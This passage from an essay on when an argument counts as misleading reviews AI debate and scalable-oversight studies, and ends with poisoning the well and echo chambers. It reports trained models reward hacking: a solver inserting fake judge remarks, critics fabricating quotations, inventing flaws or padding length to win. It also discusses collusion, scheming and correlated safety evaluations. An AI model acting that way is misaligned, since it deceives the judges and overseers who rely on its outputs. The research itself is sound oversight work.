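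The main debate group's initial accuracy was well below 50%, so it had unusual room to improve. Two other groups read the same kind of debate before discussing it. Across all three groups, which included 324 people, accuracy rose from 48% to 59%. The published percentages imply the following counts.

| What people read | Started wrong, ended right | Started right, ended wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |
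| Debate, main group | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| Debate, all three groups | 58 of 167 (35%) | 25 of 157 (16%) |

Debate led to more accurate judgments than consultancy because far fewer people abandoned a correct answer. It didn't correct a larger share of mistaken people. Rahman and colleagues similarly found that debate greatly reduced the share of correct judges who were talked out of their answers, but made no clear difference to how many mistaken judges switched to the correct answer. An opponent may be most useful for protecting people who were already right.

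The improvement may also be limited to the subtopic debated. Carro and colleagues had another 89 people read a debate on one subtopic and then answer a question on a related one. After the debate about the flight ban, for instance, the question might be about a supersonic aircraft's accident in 2000. These people were right 58.4% of the time, which in a group that size is too close to 50% to rule out chance.

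Combining people's verdicts helped more. The researchers sorted judges who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and took a majority vote in each. The groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, or from 45.8% to 65.3% when more confident judges got more weight. Some of this improvement comes from majority voting itself, because if three people judge independently and each is right 59% of the time, their majority will be right about 63% of the time. Discussion didn't help on average. People who talked the debate over in small groups were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

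AI judges had mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but it lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suspect that debate works best when it supplies facts the judge lacks, and the larger models already knew most of these facts. The small models may have been too weak to assess Claude's arguments.

The researchers also gave copies of Claude Sonnet 4 conflicting beliefs and had them discuss the debates in panels of three. Judges in the minority switched sides 25.8% of the time if they had been right and 17.7% if they had been wrong. Panels of different AI models showed the opposite pattern, though with three judges the difference between the two kinds of panel could be due to chance. Expanding the panels from three judges to seven brought no clear improvement.

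With human judges, four experiments now allow a direct comparison between one arguer and two.

| Experiment | What the arguers had that the judge lacked | Right after consultancy | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | The story | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | The story | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Reference sources | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | General knowledge | 49% | 58% |

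The gap is about ten points each time. The questions, arguers and judges differed so much that the similar size is probably a coincidence, but the direction is consistent. When Michael and colleagues used GPT-4 for both roles, however, debate and consultancy came out the same.

### Rhetorical tricks in detective stories

A debate gives the truthful side a chance to reply, but the other side can still try to win by style. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues tested this in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* with four detective stories whose culprits the researchers knew. In each debate, one AI accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Both had the same story and could not invent evidence.

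The researchers wrote one plain debate for each story and 64 altered versions, 68 in all. In each altered version, one side used one of four tricks: exploiting the judge's tendency to cling to early information (*anchoring*), making the argument longer, adding professional-sounding jargon, or including logical fallacies. The side using the trick accused the culprit in some versions and the innocent suspect in others.

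Each of 369 people judged one debate. On average, the tricks shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). That shift is measured from a neutral starting point, so a side won about 17 points more often when it used a trick than when its opponent did. The estimates for individual tricks ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for extra length, but there were too few judges to establish that any one trick worked.

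The researchers kept an altered debate only if the trick had swayed at least one of six AI judges and pushed none the other way, so the average trick would probably have less effect. They also rewrote only the side using the trick, so the opponent never got to say "that's just jargon" or "that doesn't follow". The experiment shows that tricks can work despite a reply to the plain argument, but not that they can work despite the best reply to the trick itself, which is the test the definition uses.

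There is weak evidence that such a reply would help. The 88 people who correctly identified the side using a trick chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Judges who mentioned physical evidence when explaining their verdicts were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who relied on things like motive. Neither result proves that pointing out a trick or directing attention to evidence would change anyone's verdict, because more careful readers may be better at spotting tricks, using evidence and reaching the right verdict.

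Judges were also right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In the digit game, by contrast, moving last was an advantage. But Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues fixed the speaking order within each story. The truthful side spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so differences between the stories may account for some or all of the gap.

### When the judge trusts the arguer

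A consultant who is wrong half the time is convenient for comparison but unrealistic, because a real AI system may be right on most questions, and its users know that. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied people who had been told only that a model was right most of the time but not always.

Researchers asked 192 people questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language that almost nobody speaks. People were right 55% of the time before chatting with a model and 71% afterwards, which was still below the model's own accuracy of 75%. Half of them read the model's arguments for both possible answers before the chat. This group was not significantly more accurate overall than the other half, but it was right more often on the questions the model got wrong. That last result comes from an exploratory analysis, and it matches a finding by Kenton and colleagues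 with AI judges.

That pattern fits the definition fairly well. If an adviser is usually right, hearing the other side may improve average accuracy very little, but a critic only needs to expose the occasional bad argument. Someone who just wants the most right answers may still find it hard to do better than copying the adviser.

Copying the model's answers may explain why people who chatted with an unreliable model did so well in Bowman and colleagues' sandwiching test. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people who had longer conversations did worse on factual questions. Many participants may have relied on their own knowledge when they knew the answer and trusted the model otherwise, which works only while people know things the model doesn't.

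In another experiment, 106 freelancers each saw GPT-4's answers to 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. Afterwards they were more confident in the model's answers, even the wrong ones. A $15 bonus for each correct answer did not prevent this in the later group. Apparently, finding support for one of the model's claims made people trust its conclusion.

This is *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. No opponent took part in that experiment, so it doesn't show that a critic would have failed. In the 2026 version, Recchia and colleagues stress that their results apply only to the simple methods they tried. But a critic would probably find it harder to change the mind of a judge who has just spent 20 minutes collecting support for a wrong answer.

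### A judge whom no rebuttal can move

Suppose a herbalist says that foxglove tea is safe because foxglove is a natural plant, and a customer believes it. A critic points out that foxglove contains a heart poison, produces hospital records and shows how small a dose can kill. But the customer is convinced that natural things are harmless and dismisses all of it. No reply c changes the verdict, so by the definition the herbalist's argument is not misleading to this customer, and it would score zero on the graded version. An argument can pass the test because it is sound or because the judge is stubborn, and we can't tell which from the verdicts alone.

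In Rahman and colleagues' study, 61.5% of the judges who started out wrong with low confidence reached the right answer after a debate, compared with 33.3% of those who started out wrong and were at least 70% confident.

Irving and colleagues listed *belief bias*, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion seems believable, among the reasons debate might fail. Many people accept the invalid argument "all flowers need water; roses need water; so roses are flowers" because they know that roses are flowers. The mistake becomes obvious when "dogs" replaces "roses". Belief bias is a particular problem in debate because the arguers pursue a single line of dispute, which may rest on a premise that both of them accept but the judge does not. Neither arguer then has any reason to defend that premise.

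Adding judges can even out random mistakes but not shared ones. If each judge independently has a 60% chance of being right, a majority of three is right 65% of the time and a majority of seven 71%. If a misconception lowers each judge's chance to 40%, the figures fall to 35% and 29%, so adding judges makes the verdict worse. Irving and colleagues suggested giving more weight to people who do well on tests of open-mindedness and thinking ability, which partly predict who is prone to belief bias. They also suggested that instructions can matter, since people score higher on science tests when asked what is known instead of what they personally believe. If these remedies fail, it may be enough to know which questions people can't judge reliably and keep debates away from them.

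### Letting the critic overrule the judge

Often nobody knows which questions those are. In 2025, Hilton and Irving of the UK AISI, the AI Security Institute, proposed a debate that tolerates a limited number of human errors without anyone having to locate them. They start from an imaginary procedure like M, which follows every line of argument and asks a human to settle the small questions at the end. Their protocol then works as follows:

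1. The designers assume that the human is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ. A distribution here is a list of possible questions with a frequency for each.
2. One arguer, Alice, tries to establish a statement, and the other, Bob, acts as the critic.
3. Bob chooses a rule that marks the questions on which he will reject the human's answer. The rule may mark at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from μ.
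4. Whenever the debate reaches a marked question, Bob may replace the human's answer with any answer he likes. On all other questions, the human's answer stands.

If both arguers have unlimited ability, Alice can win if and only if she has an argument that survives every possible choice of rule. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can overrule ten answers. Alice says a bridge is safe. If her case depends on a single human judgment that a crack is harmless, Bob overrules that judgment and wins. If it depends on a majority of 21 separate inspections, all favourable, Bob can overrule only ten of them, and Alice still wins by 11 to 10.

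The same allowance would help the critic-based definition handle the case of the foxglove customer. A critic who could overrule the answer "natural things can't do harm" would reverse the verdict, so the herbalist's argument would count as misleading. But critics can also overrule correct answers, so a sound argument that depends on one unusual but accurate judgment would count as misleading too.

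The unsolved problem is how to choose the distribution μ. It could describe the questions people normally face or the questions that trained arguers bring up at the end of their debates, and Hilton and Irving warn that these may be very different. Suppose people answer 99.5% of ordinary questions correctly but always fail at one kind of probability puzzle, which makes up the other 0.5%. Arguers trained to win might learn to steer every debate towards that kind of puzzle. People would then stay within the 1% error limit on ordinary questions but still be wrong in every debate.

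Bob's allowance wouldn't fix such debates. These puzzles are so rare among ordinary questions that he could overrule the answers to all of them and defeat true claims as easily as false ones. A commenter on the proposal similarly objected that the questions relevant to any one dispute may be such a tiny share of all questions that Bob can always reject every answer to them.

Researchers could prevent this by measuring ε against the questions that come up in debates, which they can identify by watching trained arguers. But they would then have to assume that people are seldom wrong about those questions, even though one arguer may have chosen them because people get them wrong. The error rates in the experiments above don't show whether this assumption holds, because they concern verdicts on whole debates, not answers to the small questions at the end.

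Bob's rule is also too large to write down, since it has to cover every question that might arise. Hilton and Irving suggest freezing a copy of Bob before the debate begins, and they call this copy Cliff. For each question, the designers ask Cliff whether to reject the human's answer, then reset him so that he can't adapt to earlier questions. They can test him on a sample from μ to check that he doesn't reject too many answers. However, Cliff would need to work out his whole strategy in advance, and Hilton and Irving aren't sure how to let him develop it as the debate proceeds.

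Someone must also choose ε without knowing the correct answers. One suggestion in the discussion of the proposal was to give a sample of the questions to teams of experts with much more time and see how often they disagree with the ordinary judge. Another was to raise ε until debates stop producing useful answers and then lower it slightly. That would find the largest error rate the designers can tolerate, but people may actually make mistakes more often than that.

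## What if the critic is mistaken or dishonest?

Suppose a florist is about to buy a second-hand van because the seller's report says the engine is sound. A critic warns that the timing chain is about to snap, the seller fails to reassure the florist, and the florist decides not to buy. Under the critic-based definition, the report was misleading. But if the critic was wrong about the chain, the report was accurate and the florist has missed out on a good van.

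The obvious fix is to count only reversals by trustworthy critics, but then someone has to decide who is trustworthy, and this leads to a *regress of trust*. The florist could ask a second mechanic about the first, but would then need a reason to trust the second, and so on.

A good track record can stop the regress, but only if somebody found out the right answers in the earlier cases. The critic can also stop it by showing the florist the worn chain, since the florist then doesn't need to trust the critic. OpenAI relied on this second method when it presented debate, which should end in a claim "simple enough for direct judging". If neither method is possible, the florist has to trust somebody without being able to check.

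### Four ways a critic can fail

The florist's critic might be:

- *Honest but wrong.* A mechanic hears a rattle and sincerely blames the timing chain, when the cause is a loose heat shield.
- *Dishonest.* A rival dealer invents a crash in the van's history.
- *Blind to the same things as the seller.* A mechanic uses the same make of diagnostic reader as the seller did, with the same software fault, and also finds nothing wrong.
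- *Colluding with the seller.* An inspector who secretly takes a commission from the seller complains about a scratched door, watches the seller knock £50 off the price, and doesn't mention the failing gearbox. The florist concludes that someone has looked hard for faults and found only a scratch.

Mistaken and dishonest critics can make a sound argument count as misleading if the seller can't refute them. (A true statement can do the same, as in the Tom Grabit case.)

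An inspector who colludes with the seller can hide the gearbox problem from the florist, but the seller's report is still misleading if an honest mechanic could have exposed it. The definition also still works when several mechanics share a blind spot, as long as another mechanic lacks it. But if every available mechanic uses the faulty reader, nobody can reverse the verdict, and the report doesn't count as misleading under the definition.

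### Can people tell good advisers from bad ones?

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people learn from experience how far to trust an adviser. In each of four experiments, participants answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of these with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. In the first three experiments, the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to make things up.

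The first four conversations gave the adviser a track record. It argued for the right answer every time with some participants, never with others, and, in some experiments, half the time with a third group. In the fifth conversation it always contradicted the participant's original answer, so it acted as a critic of something the participant already believed. The table shows how often participants then switched to the adviser's answer.

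| Experiment | Correct answers shown after each conversation? | Adviser right in all four earlier conversations | Adviser wrong in all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: participants unsure of their answer | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2: participants unsure of their answer | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3: participants sure of their answer | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3: participants sure of their answer | No | 38% | 48% |

The third experiment is the most informative, because the researchers randomly decided who got feedback. The last question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the adviser always gave wrong advice on it, whatever its record. Without feedback, the consistently wrong adviser talked people out of their correct answer 48% of the time and the previously reliable one 38% of the time, a gap that could be due to chance. With feedback, people followed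 the consistently wrong adviser much less often.

So a track record protects people only if someone tells them what it is, and even then the protection can be weak. In the first experiment, people who had just seen the adviser get four answers wrong rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but 61% of them still followed its advice on a question they were unsure about.

People without feedback could sometimes tell good advice from bad. When the adviser disagreed with them during the first four conversations of the second experiment, they accepted its answer 83% of the time if it was right and 53% if it was wrong. But in the last conversation they followed both advisers equally often, so they apparently rejected some bad arguments without concluding that the adviser was bad.

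Participants also could not tell an honest mistake from a lie. In the first experiment, they rated how likely it was that the adviser had made errors, and how likely it was that someone had instructed it to argue for wrong answers. For the adviser that was always wrong, the average ratings were 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7, respectively. The distinction matters because a mistaken critic may only need better information, whereas someone has to check everything a dishonest critic says.

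Trust in the AI also started high and had little room to grow. The fourth experiment, with participants recruited online, compared GPT-5 with human advisers. In the first conversation, before the adviser had a track record, participants who disagreed with their adviser switched to the adviser's answer 83% of the time when it was GPT-5 and 50% of the time when it was a human.

Being right made AI advisers more persuasive only when people were already confident in their answers. Jones and colleagues combined the first and last conversations from their experiments, leaving out those in which the adviser's record was confounded with whether its current advice was true. Among people who were 50% confident in their original answer, the AI was about equally persuasive whether it was right or wrong. Among people who were 90% confident, it was about 17 percentage points more persuasive when it was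 right. Most of this gap arose because people who were correct were much harder to persuade when they were confident. But confidence was a poor guide to who was correct, since 45% of answers given with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

The researchers picked questions that people often get wrong, and they paid nothing for right answers. Participants had only five short conversations, all in one sitting. Someone who uses an AI adviser for months with their own money at stake might learn more. But the people in the second and third experiments had a stronger signal than most users get, since the adviser was wrong every time. Without feedback, this made no difference to whether they followed its advice.

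### Critics that invent flaws

If people can't reliably spot flaws, AI critics might do it for them. In two early attempts, William Saunders and colleagues used models to critique summaries in 2022, and OpenAI used its CriticGPT model to look for bugs in computer code in 2024. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that the critiques helped people find flaws, but the critics sometimes described problems that weren't there. Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models were better critics but wrote answers that were harder to criticise.

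A critic may report a nonexistent flaw by mistake, but if researchers reward it for winning, it can also learn to invent flaws. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. (RLAIF is a method of training an AI model on another model's judgments.) They trained one Google Gemini model as both a solver, which answered difficult mathematics problems, and a critic, which argued that the solver's answer was wrong. A weaker model then judged eight times whether the answer was correct. If six of the eight votes favoured the solver, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only for measurement.

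Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge by inserting remarks that seemed to come from the judge. By 60% of the way through training, it did this in nearly every solution. The judge's approval rose while the solver's accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level, compared with a peak of 72.6% without one. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%.

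In early runs, the critic learned to win by writing longer critiques, because the judge tended to believe whoever wrote more. It was soon winning on almost every problem. The researchers fixed this by capping critiques at 50 to 150 words, depending on the run. They think critics will learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains them, and they admit that a word limit also stops a critic from explaining a subtle error properly.

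Telling the critic to be honest didn't help. One set of instructions called it an "Honest Broker" and told it to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training, but by the end it rarely did, and it quibbled over details such as whether a problem was about real or complex numbers. A critic told to attack the solution ended up behaving the same way, presumably because both received more reward whenever the judge rejected the solver's answer.

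Without a word limit, the critic could reverse the judge's verdict on bad and good solutions alike (b and g were both very high), so a reversal was almost no evidence that a solution was wrong. The word limit seems to have lowered g enough to make reversals useful evidence.

### Critics that may agree

Elasky and colleagues didn't require the critic to attack. One AI model wrote a solution, and a second copy of that model, acting as critic, said whether it agreed and why. Both could win or both could lose. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. The judge could see the whole problem, so the critic wasn't just passing on evidence the judge couldn't see.

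The researchers tried five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge and compared each with a consultancy in which the solver defended its own answer. In the three pairings where the critic helped, the judge accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions than in the consultancy and rejected about as many right ones. When these critics erred, they usually approved a wrong solution and seldom invented a flaw. We would expect this kind of error from a critic with the same blind spots as the solver, and here the solver and critic were the same model.

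In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and its presence seems to have made the judge check less. When Elasky and colleagues reviewed a sample of correct verdicts from one of these judges, they found that it had worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. The judge had started summarising what each side said instead of checking it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but before relying on a critic, the researchers suggest testing whether it spots errors better than the judge does and whether the judge will check what it says.

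*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* goes further and has the two sides cooperate. The researchers chose 620 expert-level questions on which two strong models disagreed and one of them was right. The models looked for the *crux*, the premise or step that their disagreement depended on. After each of up to five rounds, either model could keep its answer or adopt the other's. A weaker model then gave the verdict and was right 62.1% of the time on average, compared with 49.2% after an ordinary debate and 19.6% with no help.

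That is a clear improvement for a weak judge, although always siding with the stronger model in each pair would have scored about 65%. Stronger judges did slightly better with debate. The judge also rarely had to settle a disagreement, because the models reached agreement in all but 12 discussions. One of the judges, GPT-4o-mini, accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. Nearly all of its wrong verdicts must therefore have come from discussions in which one model started with the right answer and then gave it up.

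The researchers call these cases *agreement traps*. As far as anyone knows, the models weren't colluding, but if they had been, the judge would have seen much the same exchange, with two experts airing a disagreement and then settling it. The study assumes that the models are honest and describes debate and cooperation as similarly vulnerable if they aren't. Debate at least reduces the motive to collude. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the two rewards always added up to 1, so the solver and the critic couldn't increase their combined reward by helping each other.

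### Making the critic show its evidence

The most direct way to stop the regress is to ignore any criticism that doesn't point to something the judge can check. An experiment by Jones and colleagues, their third, gives some support for this, because reasons helped people tell true answers from false ones. Half the participants saw only a one-line hint naming one answer as correct. Without feedback, those who disagreed with the hint in the first four rounds switched to a true answer 25% of the time and to a false one 32% of the time. In conversations, where the adviser had to give reasons, the figures were 81% and 48%.

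However, reasons also made the liar more effective, so they help the judge only if the judge can recognize bad ones. On the last question, where the adviser was always wrong, the adviser persuaded people 42% of the time through conversation and only 17% of the time through hints.

This can work well, as it did on a question about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day. Participants had to say when it would be half the size it reaches on day 10, and the answer is day 9. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to argue for day 5, it gave up and admitted the truth in 54% of conversations, because anyone can double a number a few times and see that day 5 is far too early. But on 11 of the 30 questions, no adviser gave up.

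The rule also has a drawback, because people with the right answer often give bad reasons for it. When the human advisers in the fourth experiment argued for a true answer, 35% of their conversations contained a false statement, such as the claim that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity". For GPT-5, the figure was about 5%. A judge who found that the helium claim was false might reject a correct answer. The rule therefore favours critics who are good at explaining, and it excludes experts such as the museum curator who could sense a forgery but not say why.

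### Letting the first arguer answer

The stable reversal test already includes a right of reply, which should help most against a critic who lies. Kenton and colleagues tried it with a judge they had deliberately weakened by preventing private reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words. The critic learned to make up quotations from the solution and falsely claim that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge often accepted these claims. When the solver could reply, the judge's verdicts became more accurate and focused more on the mathematics. The solver's accuracy came close to its level with the normal judge and no reply.

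The solver learned to use capital letters in its replies and to accuse the critic of bad faith, which suggests that it was partly competing for the judge's trust. A program that marks genuine quotations, like the one in the earlier experiments with hidden stories, would have exposed the invented quotations with less effort.

By contrast, Elasky and colleagues found that replies changed almost nothing. In the pairings where the critic helped, judges reached the same verdict with and without the extra rounds 94% to 99% of the time. This is probably because the critics weren't trained to win and were free to agree with the solver, so they told few lies for the solver to expose. Kenton and colleagues also saw no benefit from a reply with their normal judge. A right of reply seems worth the extra rounds when the critic has an incentive to mislead and the judge is too weak to notice. Nobody can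 rule out those conditions in advance, so a cautious user of the definition would keep the right of reply.

### Punishing false criticism

Another remedy is to fine critics for false objections. Suppose a critic earns £100 for each verdict reversed, and a false objection works half the time, so a lie earns £50 on average. Auditors later establish the truth in one case in ten and fine the critic £600 if the objection was false, whether or not it worked. The expected fine for a lie is £60, so lying loses money on average. A critic who is 80% sure of an objection that is equally likely to work faces an expected fine of only £12 and will still speak up. But a critic who is only 10% sure faces an expected fine of £54 and will keep quiet, which is a bad result if the objection is that a bridge might collapse.

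The scheme also needs auditors who can find out the truth in some cases. The critic-based definition was meant to avoid the need for ground truth, and this brings it back, although only for a sample. Jones and colleagues' results suggest that even a sample would be valuable, since feedback allowed people to distinguish the two advisers. But those people received immediate, certain feedback after every question, whereas feedback on a medical or financial decision may take years and still be ambiguous.

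Kenton and colleagues tried something similar, rewarding the critic only if the judge reached the true verdict, and the critic improved slowly. When they rewarded it for its own verdict on the solution, it learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones quite well. So the critic could recognise errors but struggled to convince the judge, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were too inconsistent or too hard to change. Correct incentives may be enough to make a critic honest without making it persuasive.

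### When ten critics make the same mistake

Several independent critics should be safer than one. Suppose an argument is as likely to be bad as good, and a typical critic objects to 60% of bad arguments and 20% of good ones. If one critic has no objection, the chance that the argument is bad falls from 1 in 2 to 1 in 3. If three independent critics have no objection, it falls to 1 in 9. But if the three are copies of one AI model and always react the same way, the chance is still 1 in 3.

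*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers what this could mean for AI safety research. Some researchers hope to use AI agents to study whether the next, more capable AI system is safe. In the paper's example, the agents produce ten papers, each giving some evidence that the new system isn't *scheming*, which means secretly pursuing a goal of its own. The ten papers would be very reassuring if their evidence were independent, but if they all assume the same wrong theory of how AI systems behave, they all fail together. This could happen even if no paper contains a lie and each is correct within its stated limits.

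Agents that share weights (the numbers that training sets inside a model), data or training methods are likely to share mistakes too. Human reviewers share biases with one another, and whole fields share assumptions and methods. A human critic may not be independent of an AI arguer either, even though the two learned about the world in very different ways. Bowkis and colleagues point out that developers train AI models to produce work that people approve of. This training removes errors that people notice, so the errors that remain tend to be ones people miss.

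Comparing critics two at a time doesn't always reveal that their mistakes are connected. Bowkis and colleagues note that a group of papers can be connected even if no two of them are, and the same is true of critics. Suppose three critics each miss half of all flaws, and the flaws fall into four equally common types. All three critics miss the first type, and each also misses a different one of the other three. Any two critics then both miss a quarter of the flaws, exactly as they would if they were independent. But all three together also miss a quarter, while three independent critics would all miss only an eighth.

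Connections between papers can also appear suddenly. Several safety papers might, for different purposes, rule out an AI system manipulating its own training. Once a new system can do that, all of these papers become unreliable at once, even if their conclusions had seemed unrelated.

Safety engineers sometimes draw a *Bayesian belief network*, a diagram with probabilities that records which pieces of evidence depend on the same assumption. This works for assumptions somebody has thought to write down. Alternatively, an AI agent could select a few key papers for reviewers to compare closely for shared assumptions. Reviewers would have fewer connections to trace but would have to trust the agent's judgment about which papers matter.

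## What if the deceiver discredits critics in advance?

A salesman offers a retired teacher a savings scheme that pays 12% a year. "Your bank will call this a fraud," he adds. "Banks say that about anyone who takes their deposits." The teacher decides to invest. An adviser at her bank then tells her, correctly, that the scheme owns nothing and pays existing customers with new customers' money. Because the salesman predicted this objection, the teacher dismisses it and invests.

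The adviser is honest, competent and right, but there is no reversal, so under the critic-based definition the sales pitch was not misleading. The customer who believed in foxglove tea also ignored a good rebuttal, but the herbalist hadn't caused that stubbornness. Here the salesman made the rebuttal fail by slandering the bank. If he had only lied about the scheme, the adviser could have exposed him, and the pitch would have counted as misleading.

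### Newman's complaint

The name for this tactic, *poisoning the well*, comes from a religious quarrel. The novelist and clergyman Charles Kingsley had accused John Henry Newman, a convert to Catholicism, of teaching that Catholic priests need not value truth for its own sake. Newman protested, and Kingsley replied with a pamphlet. At the end of it he doubted "every word Dr. Newman may write", arguing that Catholic moralists allowed equivocation and that any denial might be an example of it.

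Newman, in *Part 1. Mr. Kingsley's Method of Disputation*, published in April 1864, accused Kingsley of trying "to poison the wells" by discrediting his replies in advance. If Newman wrote calmly, Kingsley could call him a smooth hypocrite, and if he cleared up a difficulty, Kingsley could call his answer suspiciously neat. Newman wrote, "The more triumphant are my statements, the more certain will be my defeat." He compared himself to a sane man locked in an asylum by mistake, who pleads his case to visitors and hears them remark on how naturally he talks.

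This is worse than what happened to the teacher, who merely gave the adviser's words no weight. A reader who fully accepted Kingsley's warning would count a good reply *against* Newman, so a better critic would be less likely to cause a reversal. (Newman was confident that his readers would believe him anyway.)

In *Ad Hominem Arguments*, the philosopher Douglas Walton classes poisoning the well as one of five kinds of personal attack. In *Poisoning the Well*, Walton (2006) says the tactic is wrong because two people who agree to discuss an issue each have a right to put forward arguments, and the poisoner improperly takes that right from the other. On this account, the tactic can be a fallacy even if everything the poisoner says about the opponent is true.

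Some attacks on a speaker are fair, though. In *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, Hitchcock discusses a fur-trade executive who responded to Brigitte Bardot's campaign against Canada's seal hunt by listing her French convictions for inciting hatred. Hitchcock thinks this was relevant because the press had reported no arguments from Bardot, only an appeal that drew attention because she was famous.

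That suggests that an attack on a speaker can make their word less credible but has no bearing on anything the listener can check alone. The salesman has given the teacher a reason to doubt what the adviser says about the scheme, but not to ignore the scheme's own bank statements, if the adviser can get them.

### Can a warning mislead a rational listener?

Begby (2021) argues in *Evidential Preemption* that a rational listener could react as the teacher did, so the reaction need not be a sign of gullibility. If you are justified in taking someone's word, you are normally also justified in assuming that they have weighed the evidence properly. So when they add that other people will tell you the opposite, you can reasonably infer that they have considered the opposing case and rejected it.

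Butzer (2024), in *Against Evidential Preemption*, repeats one of Begby's examples. In 2015, the broadcaster Bill O'Reilly told his audience that President Obama would blame falling wages on the recession he inherited, but that the real causes were automation and the high cost of doing business. Begby thinks such warnings can be harmless, as when a doctor prepares a patient for frightening claims on the internet. But a manipulator can also use an audience's trust to protect a false belief, which Begby calls "epistemic grooming".

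A short calculation shows how this can work. Suppose that after the pitch the teacher thinks the scheme is 80% likely to be sound, which is odds of 4 to 1. She also thinks that a bank adviser would call a fraudulent scheme a fraud 80% of the time and a sound one a fraud 10% of the time. When the adviser calls it a fraud, her odds become

*4 × (0.10 / 0.80) = 0.5,*

or a probability of 33%, and her verdict reverses. Now suppose the salesman has convinced her that banks call 95% of rival schemes frauds, whether they are or not. Then her odds are

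*4 × (0.95 / 0.95) = 4,*

and she stays at 80%. She has made no mistake in her arithmetic. The warning worked by changing what she believes about banks.

Merely predicting the criticism wouldn't be enough. Suppose the salesman says only that her bank will call the scheme a fraud, and she is certain that it will but thinks as well of banks as before. The adviser's words then won't surprise her or change her mind, because her confidence in the scheme should already have dropped to 33% when the salesman told her what was coming.

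Butzer's main objection to Begby is that a warning that others disagree is itself evidence of disagreement, which a rational listener takes into account immediately. If a stranger tells you that it is 2 PM but warns that others may say 4 PM, you should trust the stranger less than if they had just told you the time. A law professor's warning may seem to work against the opinions of people in a bar, but anyone who trusts the professor would have discounted those opinions without it, and the warning doesn't work against other law professors.

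Begby replied that preemption is most powerful when the listener has good reason to trust the speaker and knows nothing about the critic. Butzer answers that even then the news of a disagreement should count for something, if only a little. (Butzer ends by assuring readers that any defence Begby mounts will fail, which is presumably a joke.)

Butzer seems right about warnings that only mention disagreement. But Begby also describes warnings that discredit the source, which Butzer's paper deliberately sets aside. The salesman's remark about why banks lie is one of these. If he were the teacher's nephew and had worked in a bank for ten years, she might reasonably believe him. Discrediting critics in advance can therefore defeat the critic-based test even when the judge reasons perfectly.

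Discrediting critics in advance can also make the verdict depend on who speaks first. The philosopher Thomas Kelly imagines two equally good experts, each ready to discredit the other, and a listener who tosses a coin to decide which to consult first. If the first warning always works, the listener's final belief depends on the coin toss. Begby agrees that the warning should fail in this case, because the listener knows about the coin, but most people don't know how luck determined whom they heard first.

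### The dogmatism paradox

A salesman could give the teacher an argument that she should ignore everyone. Saul Kripke presented the argument in a 1972 lecture, and Gilbert Harman published a version the next year. Suppose you know that your train leaves at 9:10. Then any evidence that it leaves at another time is misleading, because it is evidence against something true. You should disregard evidence you know is misleading, so if the departure board shows 9:40, you can ignore it.

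This reasoning is flawed, because nobody should treat a departure board like that. *Dogmatism and Dogmatism* quotes Harman's answer that actually having the evidence can make a difference. *The Kripke-Harman Dogmatism Paradox* (2011) gives the usual version of this solution. Before you look at the board, you know that the train leaves at 9:10, and you can infer that any evidence against this would be misleading. Once you have seen the board, your total evidence no longer supports 9:10 strongly enough for you to know it, so you can't use it to dismiss the board.

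Kripke later pointed out that his puzzle was about a resolution made in advance, where you decide now, while you still know the truth, not to let later evidence affect you. A poisoner asks the listener for this kind of resolution. It can be sensible, since someone who knows that a caller is a swindler may do well to hang up before he starts his pitch. But someone who is wrong can make the same resolution and feel just as sure.

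### Bubbles and echo chambers

When a whole community discredits its critics, Nguyen, in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, calls it an *echo chamber*. Nguyen distinguishes this from an *epistemic bubble*, in which people don't hear from the other side, often by accident. Someone who gets all their news from like-minded friends may be in a bubble, which an outsider can burst by telling them what they have missed. People in an echo chamber may hear from outsiders all the time but have learned to distrust them.

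The critic-based definition works well for bubbles because it depends only on what a critic *could* do, even if none has reached the people inside. But in an echo chamber, a critic who reaches people doesn't change their minds, because the deceiver has already discredited critics.

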